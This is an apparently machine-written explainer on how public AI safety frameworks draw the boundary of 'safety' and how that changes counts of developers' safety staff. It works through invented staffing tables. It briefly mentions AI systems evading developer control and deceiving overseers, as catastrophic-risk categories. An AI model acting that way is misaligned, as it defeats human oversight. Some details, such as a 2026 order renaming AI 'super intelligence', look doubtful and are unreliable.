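# Wide and narrow definitions of AI safety in public frameworks, and how they change counts of developers' safety effort

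## What "AI safety" can cover, and what a count of safety effort measures

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Governments, companies and researchers can mostly accept this loose description, but they disagree about which harms it covers. That disagreement affects measurements of how much safety work AI developers do.

An engineer can test a chatbot for racial bias by asking it the same question many times, changing only the ethnic background of the person in the question, and comparing the answers. In Japan this is AI safety work. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), written for companies that develop or provide AI systems, includes "Fairness and Inclusion" among its ten perspectives for a safety evaluation, alongside toxic output, misinformation and privacy. By contrast, when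 the UK government renamed its AI testing body from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that for most of the decade before 2024, a small group of people used the term for catastrophic and largely theoretical dangers, and that it expanded to cover nearly every downside of software automation only when products like ChatGPT arrived. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told him the term had always had the broad sense. So two careful people can get different totals for "safety work" at the same company in the same year.

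### Two boundaries

A harm-inclusive boundary defines AI safety to include social harms as well as catastrophes. Social harms are harms to people or groups from ordinary use or abuse of AI, such as a hiring tool that marks down women, a model that reveals a stranger's home address, a flood of false news stories, or lost income. A catastrophic-risk-focused boundary limits AI safety to loss of control and to misuse or accidents that could cause mass casualties or comparable damage. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a definition similar to the first, which they call the "Safety Conception", against a "Catastrophic Conception".

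People use "loss of control" for anything from a crashed program to the end of human rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines it as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Among catastrophic misuses, the biggest worry is that a model could help someone make or release chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Both dangers concern mainly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

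Real frameworks do not always fit the wide or the narrow definition. The British institute leaves out bias, which looks like a focus on catastrophic risk, but its remit includes fraud and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. These crimes are grave but don't cause mass casualties. The institute bases its remit more on security and crime than on the scale of damage, so the label "narrow" is little help in deciding whether to count a fraud-detection project as safety work.

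### Five questions that locate a boundary

Five questions pin down where a framework's line runs:

1. Which harms count?
2. How severe must they be?
3. What must cause them?
4. Which systems does the framework cover?
5. What follows when something counts?

The answers for the Japanese guide and a California law, Senate Bill 53, differ enough to show what each question captures. The law was enacted in September 2025, and its text is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

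The word "safety" does not reliably indicate which kinds of harm a framework covers. The Japanese document uses it in two senses. Plain "safety" means avoiding damage to life, body, property, mind and environment. "AI Safety" is broader and has six key elements: human-centredness, safety in the plain sense, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency. The California law's central term is "catastrophic risk", which covers death, serious injury and damage to or loss of property, but not discrimination.

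A glossary can also make a document's scope look wider than it is. Bengio and colleagues define an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction, with no limit on the kind of harm. That definition would cover a biased chatbot. But their report concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they explain in a footnote that its scope is therefore narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. A count based on the glossary definition would include kinds of harm that the report leaves out.

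The definitions also differ on how severe a harm must be. The Japanese guide sets no minimum, and one of its examples is an image system that shows mostly men when someone asks for an engineer. California's lawmakers set a minimum of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, all from a single incident. Much discrimination consists of small losses spread over thousands of separate decisions, and the single-incident condition means these losses don't count as a catastrophe, however large their total.

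Even thresholds for catastrophic harm differ widely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous model capabilities, defines "severe harm" in a footnote as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An incident that killed 200 people would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. The footnote also says that OpenAI's safety measures address many harms below that level. A threshold in a company's framework may therefore mark only where one policy begins to apply, and counting only work on harms above it would leave out work the company itself regards as safety.

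A framework can also restrict which causes count, and readers are most likely to miss this restriction. Under the California law, the damage must come from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Suppose a model's faulty dosage advice seriously injured 60 hospital patients in one incident. The incident would be severe enough to count, but it seems to fail the causal test because bad medical advice is none of the three. The law also excludes information that was already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks). The Japanese guide has no closed list of causes,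 and its perspectives cover deliberate attacks, unintended use and inaccuracy.

Frameworks also differ in which systems they cover. California's law applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its definition of "frontier developer" is therefore somewhat stricter than the everyday sense given above, and its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Japanese guide has no comparable size test. A firm that adapts someone else's model to screen job applicants could use the guide, but the California law would probably not apply to that firm's work. The choice of framework therefore affects which companies, and which of their products, belong in a count of safety effort.

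The frameworks also differ in what they require of developers. The Japanese guide offers basic concepts for companies to refer to and imposes no obligations. In California, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its assessments of that risk when it releases a new frontier model. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also covers New York and Illinois, which have enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting too.

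Legal requirements also affect counts of safety effort, because companies publish more about work that the law obliges them to write up. If a law requires a company to document catastrophic-risk assessments but not bias tests, someone who measures safety effort from public documents will probably find the assessments better recorded, whatever the real proportions inside the company.

### What a count of safety effort measures

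The effort a developer puts into safety has no single unit. People count papers, staff, money, computing power or tests, and each measures something different. Papers are public and easy to collect, but they cover only the work a company chose to publish. A headcount includes people whose work is unpublished, but doesn't show how they divide their time. Spending and computing power are closer to the resources a company commits, though outsiders rarely see either broken down by purpose. A count of tests measures activity, but a long investigation counts the same as a quick automated check unless the tests are weighted.

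Some of these figures are feasible to collect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for tracking how much of AI research has been automated, rates researcher headcount, the distribution of computing power and the share of spending on capital as relatively straightforward for companies to track. It suggests that outsiders working from public sources start with headcount and computing power. It also proposes time-tracking software to show how researchers spend their time, which would help count the work of the many people who spend part of their week on safety. Because the proposal is about automation, anyone using its metrics to measure safety effort would first need to define which work counts as safety.

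A raw total mostly reflects the size of the company, so comparisons usually rest on a share:

safety share = safety effort ÷ total effort

The numerator and denominator must use the same unit and cover the same company and period. The denominator must include everything of that kind, such as all research staff or all papers, so that where the boundary of "safety" is drawn affects only the numerator. If a counter divides by "safety plus ethics" papers instead, the result is a share of those papers rather than of all papers.

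An invented developer shows the effect. It has 200 research staff, each of whom does one kind of work.

| Work | Staff | Counted under a catastrophic-risk-focused boundary | Counted under a harm-inclusive boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether models can help make biological weapons | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Keeping AI agents under human control | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Measuring and reducing racial and gender bias | 14 | 0 | 14 |
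| Preventing leaks of personal data | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Making models more capable | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety share | | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |

The wider definition doubles the share from 10% to 20%, although no one's work has changed. The ten-point difference is the 20 people working on bias and privacy divided by the 200 in total. Whenever one definition includes everything in a narrower one, the gap between the two shares equals the share of effort on work that only the wider definition counts.

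The choice of definition also affects trends and rankings. If the company moves ten people next year from bias to keeping agents under control, the narrower count rises by half, from 10% to 15%, while the wider count stays at 20%. If a rival also has 200 researchers, with 24 working on catastrophic risks and 6 on social harms, its shares are 12% on the narrower count and 15% on the wider one. Compared with the first company's original figures, the rival is ahead on the narrower count and behind on the wider one, and both rankings are arithmetically correct.

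In real data, the boundary of "safety" is harder to see because it is set by the rules for sorting papers. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, are unusually open about their rules. They had language models classify conference papers and reported the results as a share of all accepted papers. They supplied the definition of safety themselves rather than having the models learn it from the data. Under their rules, a paper on social bias in language models counts as "ethics" unless it treats bias mainly as a frontier-safety problem. They accept that a finding such as "race research is classified as ethics" is therefore partly a result of the rules, so they add measures that do not depend on the label, such as the vocabulary each abstract uses for racial harm. Most readers of a headline percentage will never see a rule like that, even though it can determine the result.

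### The order of the work

Anyone counting safety effort should first use the five questions to identify the boundary of AI safety in their source framework or dataset, checking its footnotes and scope notes. They should then choose a boundary for their own count, which may differ from the source's if another suits their purpose better. A regulator enforcing California's law and a charity concerned with discrimination, for example, have good reasons to choose different boundaries. It is best to choose before looking at the totals, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the definition that gives the more striking result.

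The next step, sorting work by whether it fits the definition, takes most of the labour. A filter that blocks both racist abuse and instructions for nerve gas may fit only in part, so whoever is counting needs a written rule for such cases (count it whole, split it, or report it separately) that applies to every company alike. Counting makes sense only after this sorting, and only if the count and the total use the same unit.

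Someone judging another person's count needs to know which definition of AI safety the counter used, and the counter may have chosen it without noticing. If the rules for what counts as safety work are missing, readers may be unable to tell whether a low figure reflects little work or a narrow definition.

Whoever publishes the count then states what it includes as safety work beside the result, in the same sentence if possible. For the invented company, the sentence would be: "10% of research staff work on safety, counting only loss of control and mass-casualty misuse, or 20% with bias and privacy included."

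## Frameworks that make safety one property of trustworthy AI

Many governments and companies organise their work on AI risk around "trustworthy AI", an umbrella term for several properties that an AI system should have, one of which is safety. Such a framework can cover a wide range of harms but use "safety" for only a few of them. Work to reduce bias then counts as trustworthy-AI effort but not as safety effort, which is easy to miss when a company publishes a single figure for all its trustworthy-AI work.

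### Seven characteristics and a narrow "safe"

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023, after working on it for 18 months with more than 240 organisations. Use of the framework is voluntary. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), it suits organisations of all sizes in all sectors and deals with risks that may be near or distant, likely or unlikely, large or small. It therefore has no equivalent of California's revenue test or closed list of causes. Its central term is trustworthiness. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a plan for a companion document on critical infrastructure, says NIST developed the framework to "define and promote" trustworthiness.

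The chapter that matters most for counting is NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). It names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Validity and reliability are the base, because a system that doesn't do its job can't be trustworthy. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other properties.

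NIST takes its definition of "safe" from a 2022 technical specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Under this definition, a safe system does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment" when it operates under the conditions set for it. The AI Alliance, a consortium of technology companies and research institutions, calls this a "narrow sense" of safety in a guide to the framework.

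NIST's definition of "safe" is narrow only in the kinds of harm it covers. It sets no minimum severity, so a delivery robot that crushes a parked bicycle fails to meet it, although NIST asks for the most urgent attention to risks of death or serious injury. The faulty dosage advice in the earlier example clearly falls under NIST's definition, though it seemed to fall outside California's law. Anyone who wants a count focused on catastrophic risk therefore can't use the figure for "safe" from a NIST-style report without adjusting it.

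NIST lists privacy separately from safety and describes it as the norms and practices that protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity, including their control over what others learn about them. A chatbot that reveals a stranger's home address has failed on privacy. If a stalker then uses the address, someone's life is also in danger, and the chapter has no rule for deciding whether the failure belongs under privacy or safety.

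NIST also treats fairness as separate from safety, and defines it more broadly than a test for unequal answers would. It distinguishes systemic bias, which comes from the practices of institutions and society; computational and statistical bias, which often comes from unrepresentative samples; and human-cognitive bias, which affects how people read a system's output. Each can occur without anyone being prejudiced. A system whose predictions are balanced across groups may still be unfair if people with disabilities can't use it, so making a product accessible is fairness work by this definition.

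Most of that work falls outside "safe", because a hiring tool that marks down women doesn't endanger anyone's life, health or property in the ordinary sense. Medicine is an exception. If a diagnostic model misses a disease more often in one ethnic group, its unfairness endangers health, so both labels apply.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide also lists "safety" separately from fairness and privacy, but it calls the whole set "AI Safety", while NIST calls it "trustworthy AI". A test for racial bias therefore counts as AI safety work under the Japanese guide but as fairness work under the NIST framework.

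### Five activities, sorted and totalled

The invented developer from the previous section had 160 of its 200 research staff making models more capable. Suppose 20 of those 160 work on reducing errors in a coding assistant. With the four kinds of work that the other 40 do, that makes five activities to sort by NIST's characteristics.

| Activity | Staff | NIST characteristic | Counted under "safe" alone | Counted under the whole framework |
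|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether models can help make biological weapons | 12 | Safe | 12 | 12 |
| Keeping AI agents under human control | 8 | Safe | 8 | 8 |
| Measuring and reducing racial and gender bias | 14 | Fair, with harmful bias managed | 0 | 14 |
| Preventing leaks of personal data | 6 | Privacy-enhanced | 0 | 6 |
| Reducing errors in a coding assistant | 20 | Valid and reliable | 0 | 20 |
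| Share of research staff | | | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% |

The company could truthfully report either 10% for safety or 30% for trustworthy AI. A rival with identical staff might report the other figure, and a reader who thought both figures measured safety would conclude that one company does three times as much safety work as the other.

The 30% is also higher than the 20% that the same developer scored under a harm-inclusive boundary. The extra ten points come from the coding-assistant team, whose work makes the system more reliable. NIST regards reliability as a condition of trustworthiness, but few people on either side of the argument about safety would call routine debugging of a coding product safety work. The total for the whole framework is therefore a poor substitute for a harm-inclusive count. A better count would add up "safe", "privacy-enhanced" and "fair", which gives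 40 people here, and include only those "valid and reliable" projects where an error could hurt someone.

Some of the sorting is debatable. Agent control is the easiest to place, since NIST's practical advice under "safe" includes being able to shut down or modify a system, or have a human intervene, when it departs from its expected behaviour. Leaks of personal data could go under security, which covers confidentiality and the theft of training data, but moving them wouldn't change either total.

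The biological-weapons team is harder to place. The table lists it under "safe" because a weapon endangers life and the definition of "safe" doesn't mention intent. But NIST mentions abuse and misuse of a model under "secure and resilient". Counting all deliberate misuse under that heading would leave only 8 people under "safe", or 4% of staff. The framework total would still be 30%.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings to find out why it behaves as it does, raises a similar difficulty. Some developers do this research to catch a model that is deceiving them, which makes it part of their work on preventing loss of control. Under NIST's wording, though, it would go under "explainable and interpretable" rather than "safe". If 4 of the 8 people on agent control do this research, the figure for "safe" falls from 20 people to 16, or 8% of staff. The narrow heading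 can therefore miss catastrophic-risk work as well as bias work.

Anyone counting safety effort also needs a rule for projects that fit two characteristics. Suppose 5 of the 14 bias researchers work on the diagnostic model that misses disease in one ethnic group. Counting them under "safe" as well raises the "safe" figure to 25 people, or 12.5%. The whole-framework figure stays at 60 people if each person is counted once, but adding up the seven separate totals would count those five twice.

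### The OECD and EU versions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. NIST adapted the description of an AI system in its later framework partly from the 2019 text. Five of the OECD principles concern the qualities that AI should have. One covers robustness, security and safety together, while fairness and privacy fall under another, on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

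The OECD principle again separates safety from bias, but groups it with robustness and security. Work on biological weapons clearly counts, because the principle covers foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and a counter doesn't have to choose between safety and security. The coding-assistant team is harder to classify, since its work arguably counts as robustness. If that team is included, 40 people, or 20% of the developer's staff, fall under the principle. The harm-inclusive count gives the same total, but only 20 people are in both groups. The other 20 are the coding-assistant team in the OECD count and the people working on bias and privacy in the harm-inclusive count.

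The OECD's 2024 revision made misinformation harder to classify. It added misinformation to the principle that contains fairness and privacy, but the principle on robustness, security and safety now also calls for mechanisms to strengthen the integrity of information. Both additions call for respecting freedom of expression. A project that labels AI-generated news images could reasonably go under either principle, so researchers who count such projects need to state which one they used.

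An expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. Unlike the later EU AI Act, the guidelines are not legally binding. Their seven requirements include "technical robustness and safety", "privacy and data governance", and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" as separate items. The technical requirement includes accuracy and reliability, so the coding-assistant team fits there more clearly than under the OECD's principle.

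The European list also has a separate requirement for human agency and oversight, and the 8 people who keep agents under human control fit most naturally there. That leaves the biological-weapons and coding-assistant teams, with 32 people or 16% of staff, under the requirement with "safety" in its name. Work against loss of control is central to the narrowest definitions of AI safety, but it may not appear under "safety" in this framework.

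Headings that contain the word "safe" or "safety" cover 10% of the same 200 people under the NIST framework, 20% under the OECD's and 16% under the EU group's. None of these figures includes the bias team. The figures differ because of what each framework groups with safety, so anyone comparing companies across countries should sort the individual activities again under one scheme.

### Generative AI and the twelve risks

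The 2023 chapter on trustworthiness doesn't mention weapons. NIST dealt with them in a companion document, the Generative AI Profile, which NIST released on 26 July 2024 for systems that produce text, images, code and similar material. An online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists its twelve risks:

- CBRN information
- confabulation (false statements that a model presents as fact)
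- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration (how people and systems work together)
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content
- value chain and component integration (risks from parts and data that others supply)

The same list thus includes help with a nerve agent, biased chatbots and copyright disputes. The list is alphabetical, so CBRN information is not first because of its importance.

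The Profile covers more than the chapter's "safe" and is organised by risk rather than by desirable property. CBRN information is the only one of the twelve risks that clearly falls within a definition of safety focused on catastrophic risk, although some information security work might too, if it concerned attacks on a large enough scale. Loss of control is not among the headings. If a company reported tests against all twelve risks, readers would know that its testing was broad, but not how much time it had spent on biological weapons.

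NIST also tests frontier models for chemical and biological dangers, through a centre that its *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes* (2026) describe as "formerly the AI Safety Institute". The agency therefore has a broad framework, in which safety is one of seven items, and a testing centre with a much narrower remit, so the phrase "NIST's definition" of safety is too vague for a methods note.

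### The request to rewrite the framework

On 23 July 2025 the White House released America's AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 policy actions. One was for NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". In a notice above the framework's text, NIST repeats the request and says a revised version is in progress.

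As of May 2026, NIST had not published version 2.0 of the framework, according to the online summary of the framework and its Profile. In March, in slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) quoted the request and listed "Revised NIST AI RMF" (AI RMF is the framework's abbreviation) under "Looking Ahead". The framework's main page, which NIST updated with news from 7 April 2026, says that version 1.0 "is being revised".

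An executive order of 29 September 2026 then directed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", and NIST began to change its pages accordingly. The bank regulator OCC (2026) explains in a footnote to its guidance for examiners that the term refers to the technologies the government previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and growing capabilities. The term does not mean machines that outthink people. Anyone looking for a revised framework now has to search under both names.

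NIST had probably not issued a revised AI Risk Management Framework by early November 2026, so version 1.0 was still the one to cite. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name, and the laboratory's own page, updated the same day, announces no new version. NIST has meanwhile finished other work that the Action Plan prompted. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announces a report on how organisations handle AI incidents. The lack of an announcement on a web page is weak evidence that no revision exists, so anyone counting safety effort would need to check again before publishing.

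The revision's effect on counts depends on how literally NIST reads the request. The request does not mention bias or privacy. The chapter on trustworthiness does not mention misinformation or climate change, and it uses the word "diversity" only in advice to seek a wide range of input. The clearest target is elsewhere in the framework, in "Govern 3", which prioritizes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risk. That passage concerns the people who manage the risk and the processes around them. NIST could delete it without changing the definition of "safe" or any of the seven characteristics.

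A looser reading of the request could affect more of the framework. The entry on fairness opens with concerns for "equality and equity", and an editor who wanted to remove every trace of the subject might rewrite or drop it. More of the Generative AI Profile could be cut, because information integrity and environmental impacts are two of its twelve risks, but it is a separate document and the request mentions only the framework.

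If NIST did remove fairness as a characteristic, the invented developer's trustworthy-AI total would fall from 60 people to 46, or from 30% of staff to 23%, even though it still employed all 14 bias researchers. The figure for "safe" would stay at 10%. A trend line that mixed the two versions would show a drop in effort that never happened, so a count that uses NIST's categories should name the version and apply the same one to every year.

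## Frameworks that count social harms as safety

NIST, the OECD and the EU's expert group place fairness alongside safety under a broader term. Other documents use "safety" for the whole field, including social harms. They list many concerns, but the ones that come with a duty or a test matter more for a count of developer effort.

### Bletchley and New Delhi

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

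One passage of the declaration lists safety as a separate entry alongside human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and several other matters, all of which the signatories describe as "critically important". NIST's framework lists safety separately in much the same way. The declaration therefore doesn't define AI safety widely, though it is easy to misread it as doing so.

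The next passage, on "particular safety risks", is much narrower. It covers highly capable general-purpose models, and some specialised systems, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It lists deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control as causes. It sets no minimum severity, though it mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying disinformation. The safety passage therefore clearly includes only one social harm, disinformation, and not bias or privacy.

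Most of the commitments follow the narrower passage. None is legally binding. The signatories "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans. They also resolve to work on the broad range of AI risks through existing international forums, but the only agenda they set is for frontier risk, including evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. In the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the British hosts likewise described the summit's purpose as finding next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Someone who cites Bletchley as authority for counting bias work as safety is relying on its list of concerns, not on what the governments planned to do.

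The fourth summit in the series, after meetings in Seoul and Paris, took place in New Delhi in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The hosts named it the AI Impact Summit, without the word "safety". *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that 88 countries had adopted the New Delhi Declaration, including the United States, China and the UK. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91 countries and international organisations.

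The declaration has seven pillars. Most concern access and growth, such as democratising AI resources, science and social empowerment. The pillar closest to safety is on "secure and trusted" systems. The preamble, reproduced in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*, opens with the belief that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". The principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. "Secure and trusted" could cover tests for fairness or tests for weapons risks, so it is a poor basis for sorting developers' work.

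### Japan's guide after the July 2026 revision

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide is also voluntary, but it contains example tests. The institute issued version 1.20 on 7 July 2026 as *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026). This version keeps the six elements of AI safety, so a bias test still counts as a safety test. It also keeps a note that the risks include psychological and economic ones. For this, the institute cites an early description of its British counterpart, which has since dropped bias from its remit.

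The new version lists nine example test items under "fairness and inclusion". One new item checks whether an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with some independence, is accumulating skewed information from past conversations. Three of the nine concern grammar and readability, because the institute takes inclusion to mean that everyone can understand the output. A company that reported nine kinds of fairness test under this guide might have run only six that concerned bias.

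Catastrophic misuse gets less space. One example item covers whether a system withholds information useful for cyberattacks, terrorism or CBRN weapons, and also covers discriminatory language. The institute sets no pass mark or minimum number of questions for it, so a company could satisfy it with only ten prompts.

The July revision added material on control. The institute drew more than 200 descriptions of risk from 34 documents on AI agents, according to its summary of the changes, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026). It then added two perspectives to the original ten, on autonomous behaviour and on interaction with the outside environment. Some of the example tests check whether people can observe and control an agent that deletes files, raises its own access privileges or starts heavy computation. These tests are ordinary engineering, but they overlap with developers' work to prevent loss of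 control.

The institute links each perspective to one or more of the six elements. It links preventing misinformation to the element called "safety", because false information can harm a user's property or mind, but links autonomous behaviour to human-centredness, security and transparency instead. Anyone who counted only work under "safety" would therefore include a fact-checking project and leave out a team that stops agents from straying from their goals.

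The guide's scope also limits which social harms it covers. Evaluations deal mainly with direct effects on end users and, since July, on the networks, databases and other services that a system can access. Discrimination by a chatbot against the person using it is plainly in scope. A hiring tool that marks down a woman's application is at the edge of the scope, because the tool's end user is the recruiter rather than the applicant.

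The institute calls effects on wider society "socio-technical problems". It considers them important, but methods for evaluating them are still under discussion. For agents, it now asks evaluators to consider indirect effects where appropriate. It mentions lost jobs and growing isolation among the risks, but its example tests cover simpler things, such as whether users know they are dealing with an AI system and whether a person can halt a risky action.

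### China's framework and the word *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. The Chinese title of a set of industry commitments, released by a group of Chinese institutions in July 2025, uses the word once, but the official English title is "Security and Safety Commitments Framework", as IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) shows. The Chinese title of a national standard on generative AI, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), uses *anquan* twice. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology rendered it as "security" the first time and as "safety" in the subtitle, "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". A keyword count of "safety" in translated Chinese documents therefore partly measures translators' word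 choices.

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The law firm DLA Piper, in *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), says the framework aims to address the "safety, ethics, and social implications" of AI. The framework covers AI in general and sets no minimum severity. It divides risks into those inherent in the technology, such as bias and discrimination, and those that come from its use, such as help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 1.0 listed the possibility of AI escaping human control as an *ethical* risk, near the widening of social prejudice. Excluding the ethical risks to get a narrow count of safety effort would therefore also exclude loss of control.

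Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's long-standing focus on "information content", which includes speech the party considers politically harmful. A filter that blocks criticism of the government counts as *anquan* work in China, but few people elsewhere who want misinformation to count as a safety matter would accept it as safety work. International comparisons need to count such filters separately.

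Both versions are guidance. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes detailed technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, but these don't oblige companies to report anything. Version 2.0 seems to be the latest, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the updates as annual, so there may be a third version.

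The tests are in separate documents and give more weight to social harms and political content. TC260-003, a technical document that the committee published in February 2024, lists 31 risks in generated content and training data, nine of which are forms of discrimination. The pass mark is acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. The document also lists long-term dangers for providers to pay attention to, such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for those. A Chinese developer that follows it will have numbers to publish on discrimination and perhaps none on weapons, the reverse of what California's law encourages.

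The national standard took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, means it is recommended, not compulsory. In July 2026 the authorities approved a plan for a mandatory standard on the *anquan* of AI agents, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry digest. It isn't clear from the planned standard's title whether it will deal mainly with hacked agents or with agents that act against their users' wishes.

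### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried to combine all these lists in one catalogue, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They wanted to address the problem that one word can stand for several risks. For example, "privacy" may refer to a model leaking its training data or to people's freedom from government surveillance.

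The team searched an academic index and several preprint servers in April 2024 and, with expert suggestions, gathered 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these with software that learned which ones were likely to be relevant, read 91 in full and kept 43. Further expert suggestions added 31 more by December 2025. The team recorded each risk as its original authors had presented it, then adapted two existing classifications to fit the material. They excluded documents not in English and any that dealt with a single kind of risk, so a framework devoted entirely to biological weapons or to unfair decisions would not qualify.

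The causal taxonomy, one of the two classifications, records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and place 62% after deployment. These labels help with the question of what must cause a harm for it to count as a safety issue, but they can't separate social harms from catastrophes, since a romance scam and a nerve-gas attack are both intentional, human-caused and post-deployment.

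The other classification sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), an earlier edition by the same team, gives the share of risks in each domain. Its updated version covers 1,612 risks.

| Domain | Examples | Share of listed risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unequal treatment, hateful content | 15% |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems | 12% |
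| Misinformation | False answers, loss of a shared reality | 4% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of autonomy | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Worse jobs, concentrated power | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals, unreliable systems | 26% |

Only the last domain has "safety" in its name, so the repository contains a narrower use of the word even though it covers almost every harm anyone has attributed to AI. A company could therefore cite it in support of a wide definition or a fairly narrow one.

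However, only part of that domain concerns catastrophic risks. Of its 26 percentage points, 11 concern AI systems that pursue their own goals or have dangerous capabilities. Another 12 concern unreliable or opaque systems, and most of the rest concern interactions among several AI systems. Weapons and cyberattacks, which account for 5 points, are in a separate domain on malicious actors. A rough count of catastrophic risks would add those 5 points to the 11 and reach 16% of listed risks, which is probably too high because many cyberattacks are small.

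These percentages measure how often authors listed a risk. They don't measure how likely or severe it is, which Slattery and colleagues could not record, or how much work developers do on it. The individual frameworks also cover less than their titles suggest: on average 8 of the 24 subdomains, and never more than 20.

At the invented developer, a staff count based on the "safety" domain would include the 8 people who keep agents under control and, because the domain includes lack of capability, the 20 who reduce errors in a coding assistant. That makes 28 people, or 14% of staff, without the 12 who test for biological weapons. Those 12 could also go under "dangerous capabilities", which would raise the count to 40, or 20%. The bias and privacy teams are in other domains either way.

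The team offers the subdomains as a voluntary checklist for design reviews and audits. It has not yet tested whether independent users would sort new risks in the same way, so anyone who uses the scheme to count safety work should have two people classify a sample separately and compare the results. In the 2026 article, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses them. A spreadsheet that lists only "4.2" could therefore count fraud prevention as work on cyberattacks and weapons.

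## Frameworks limited to catastrophic harm

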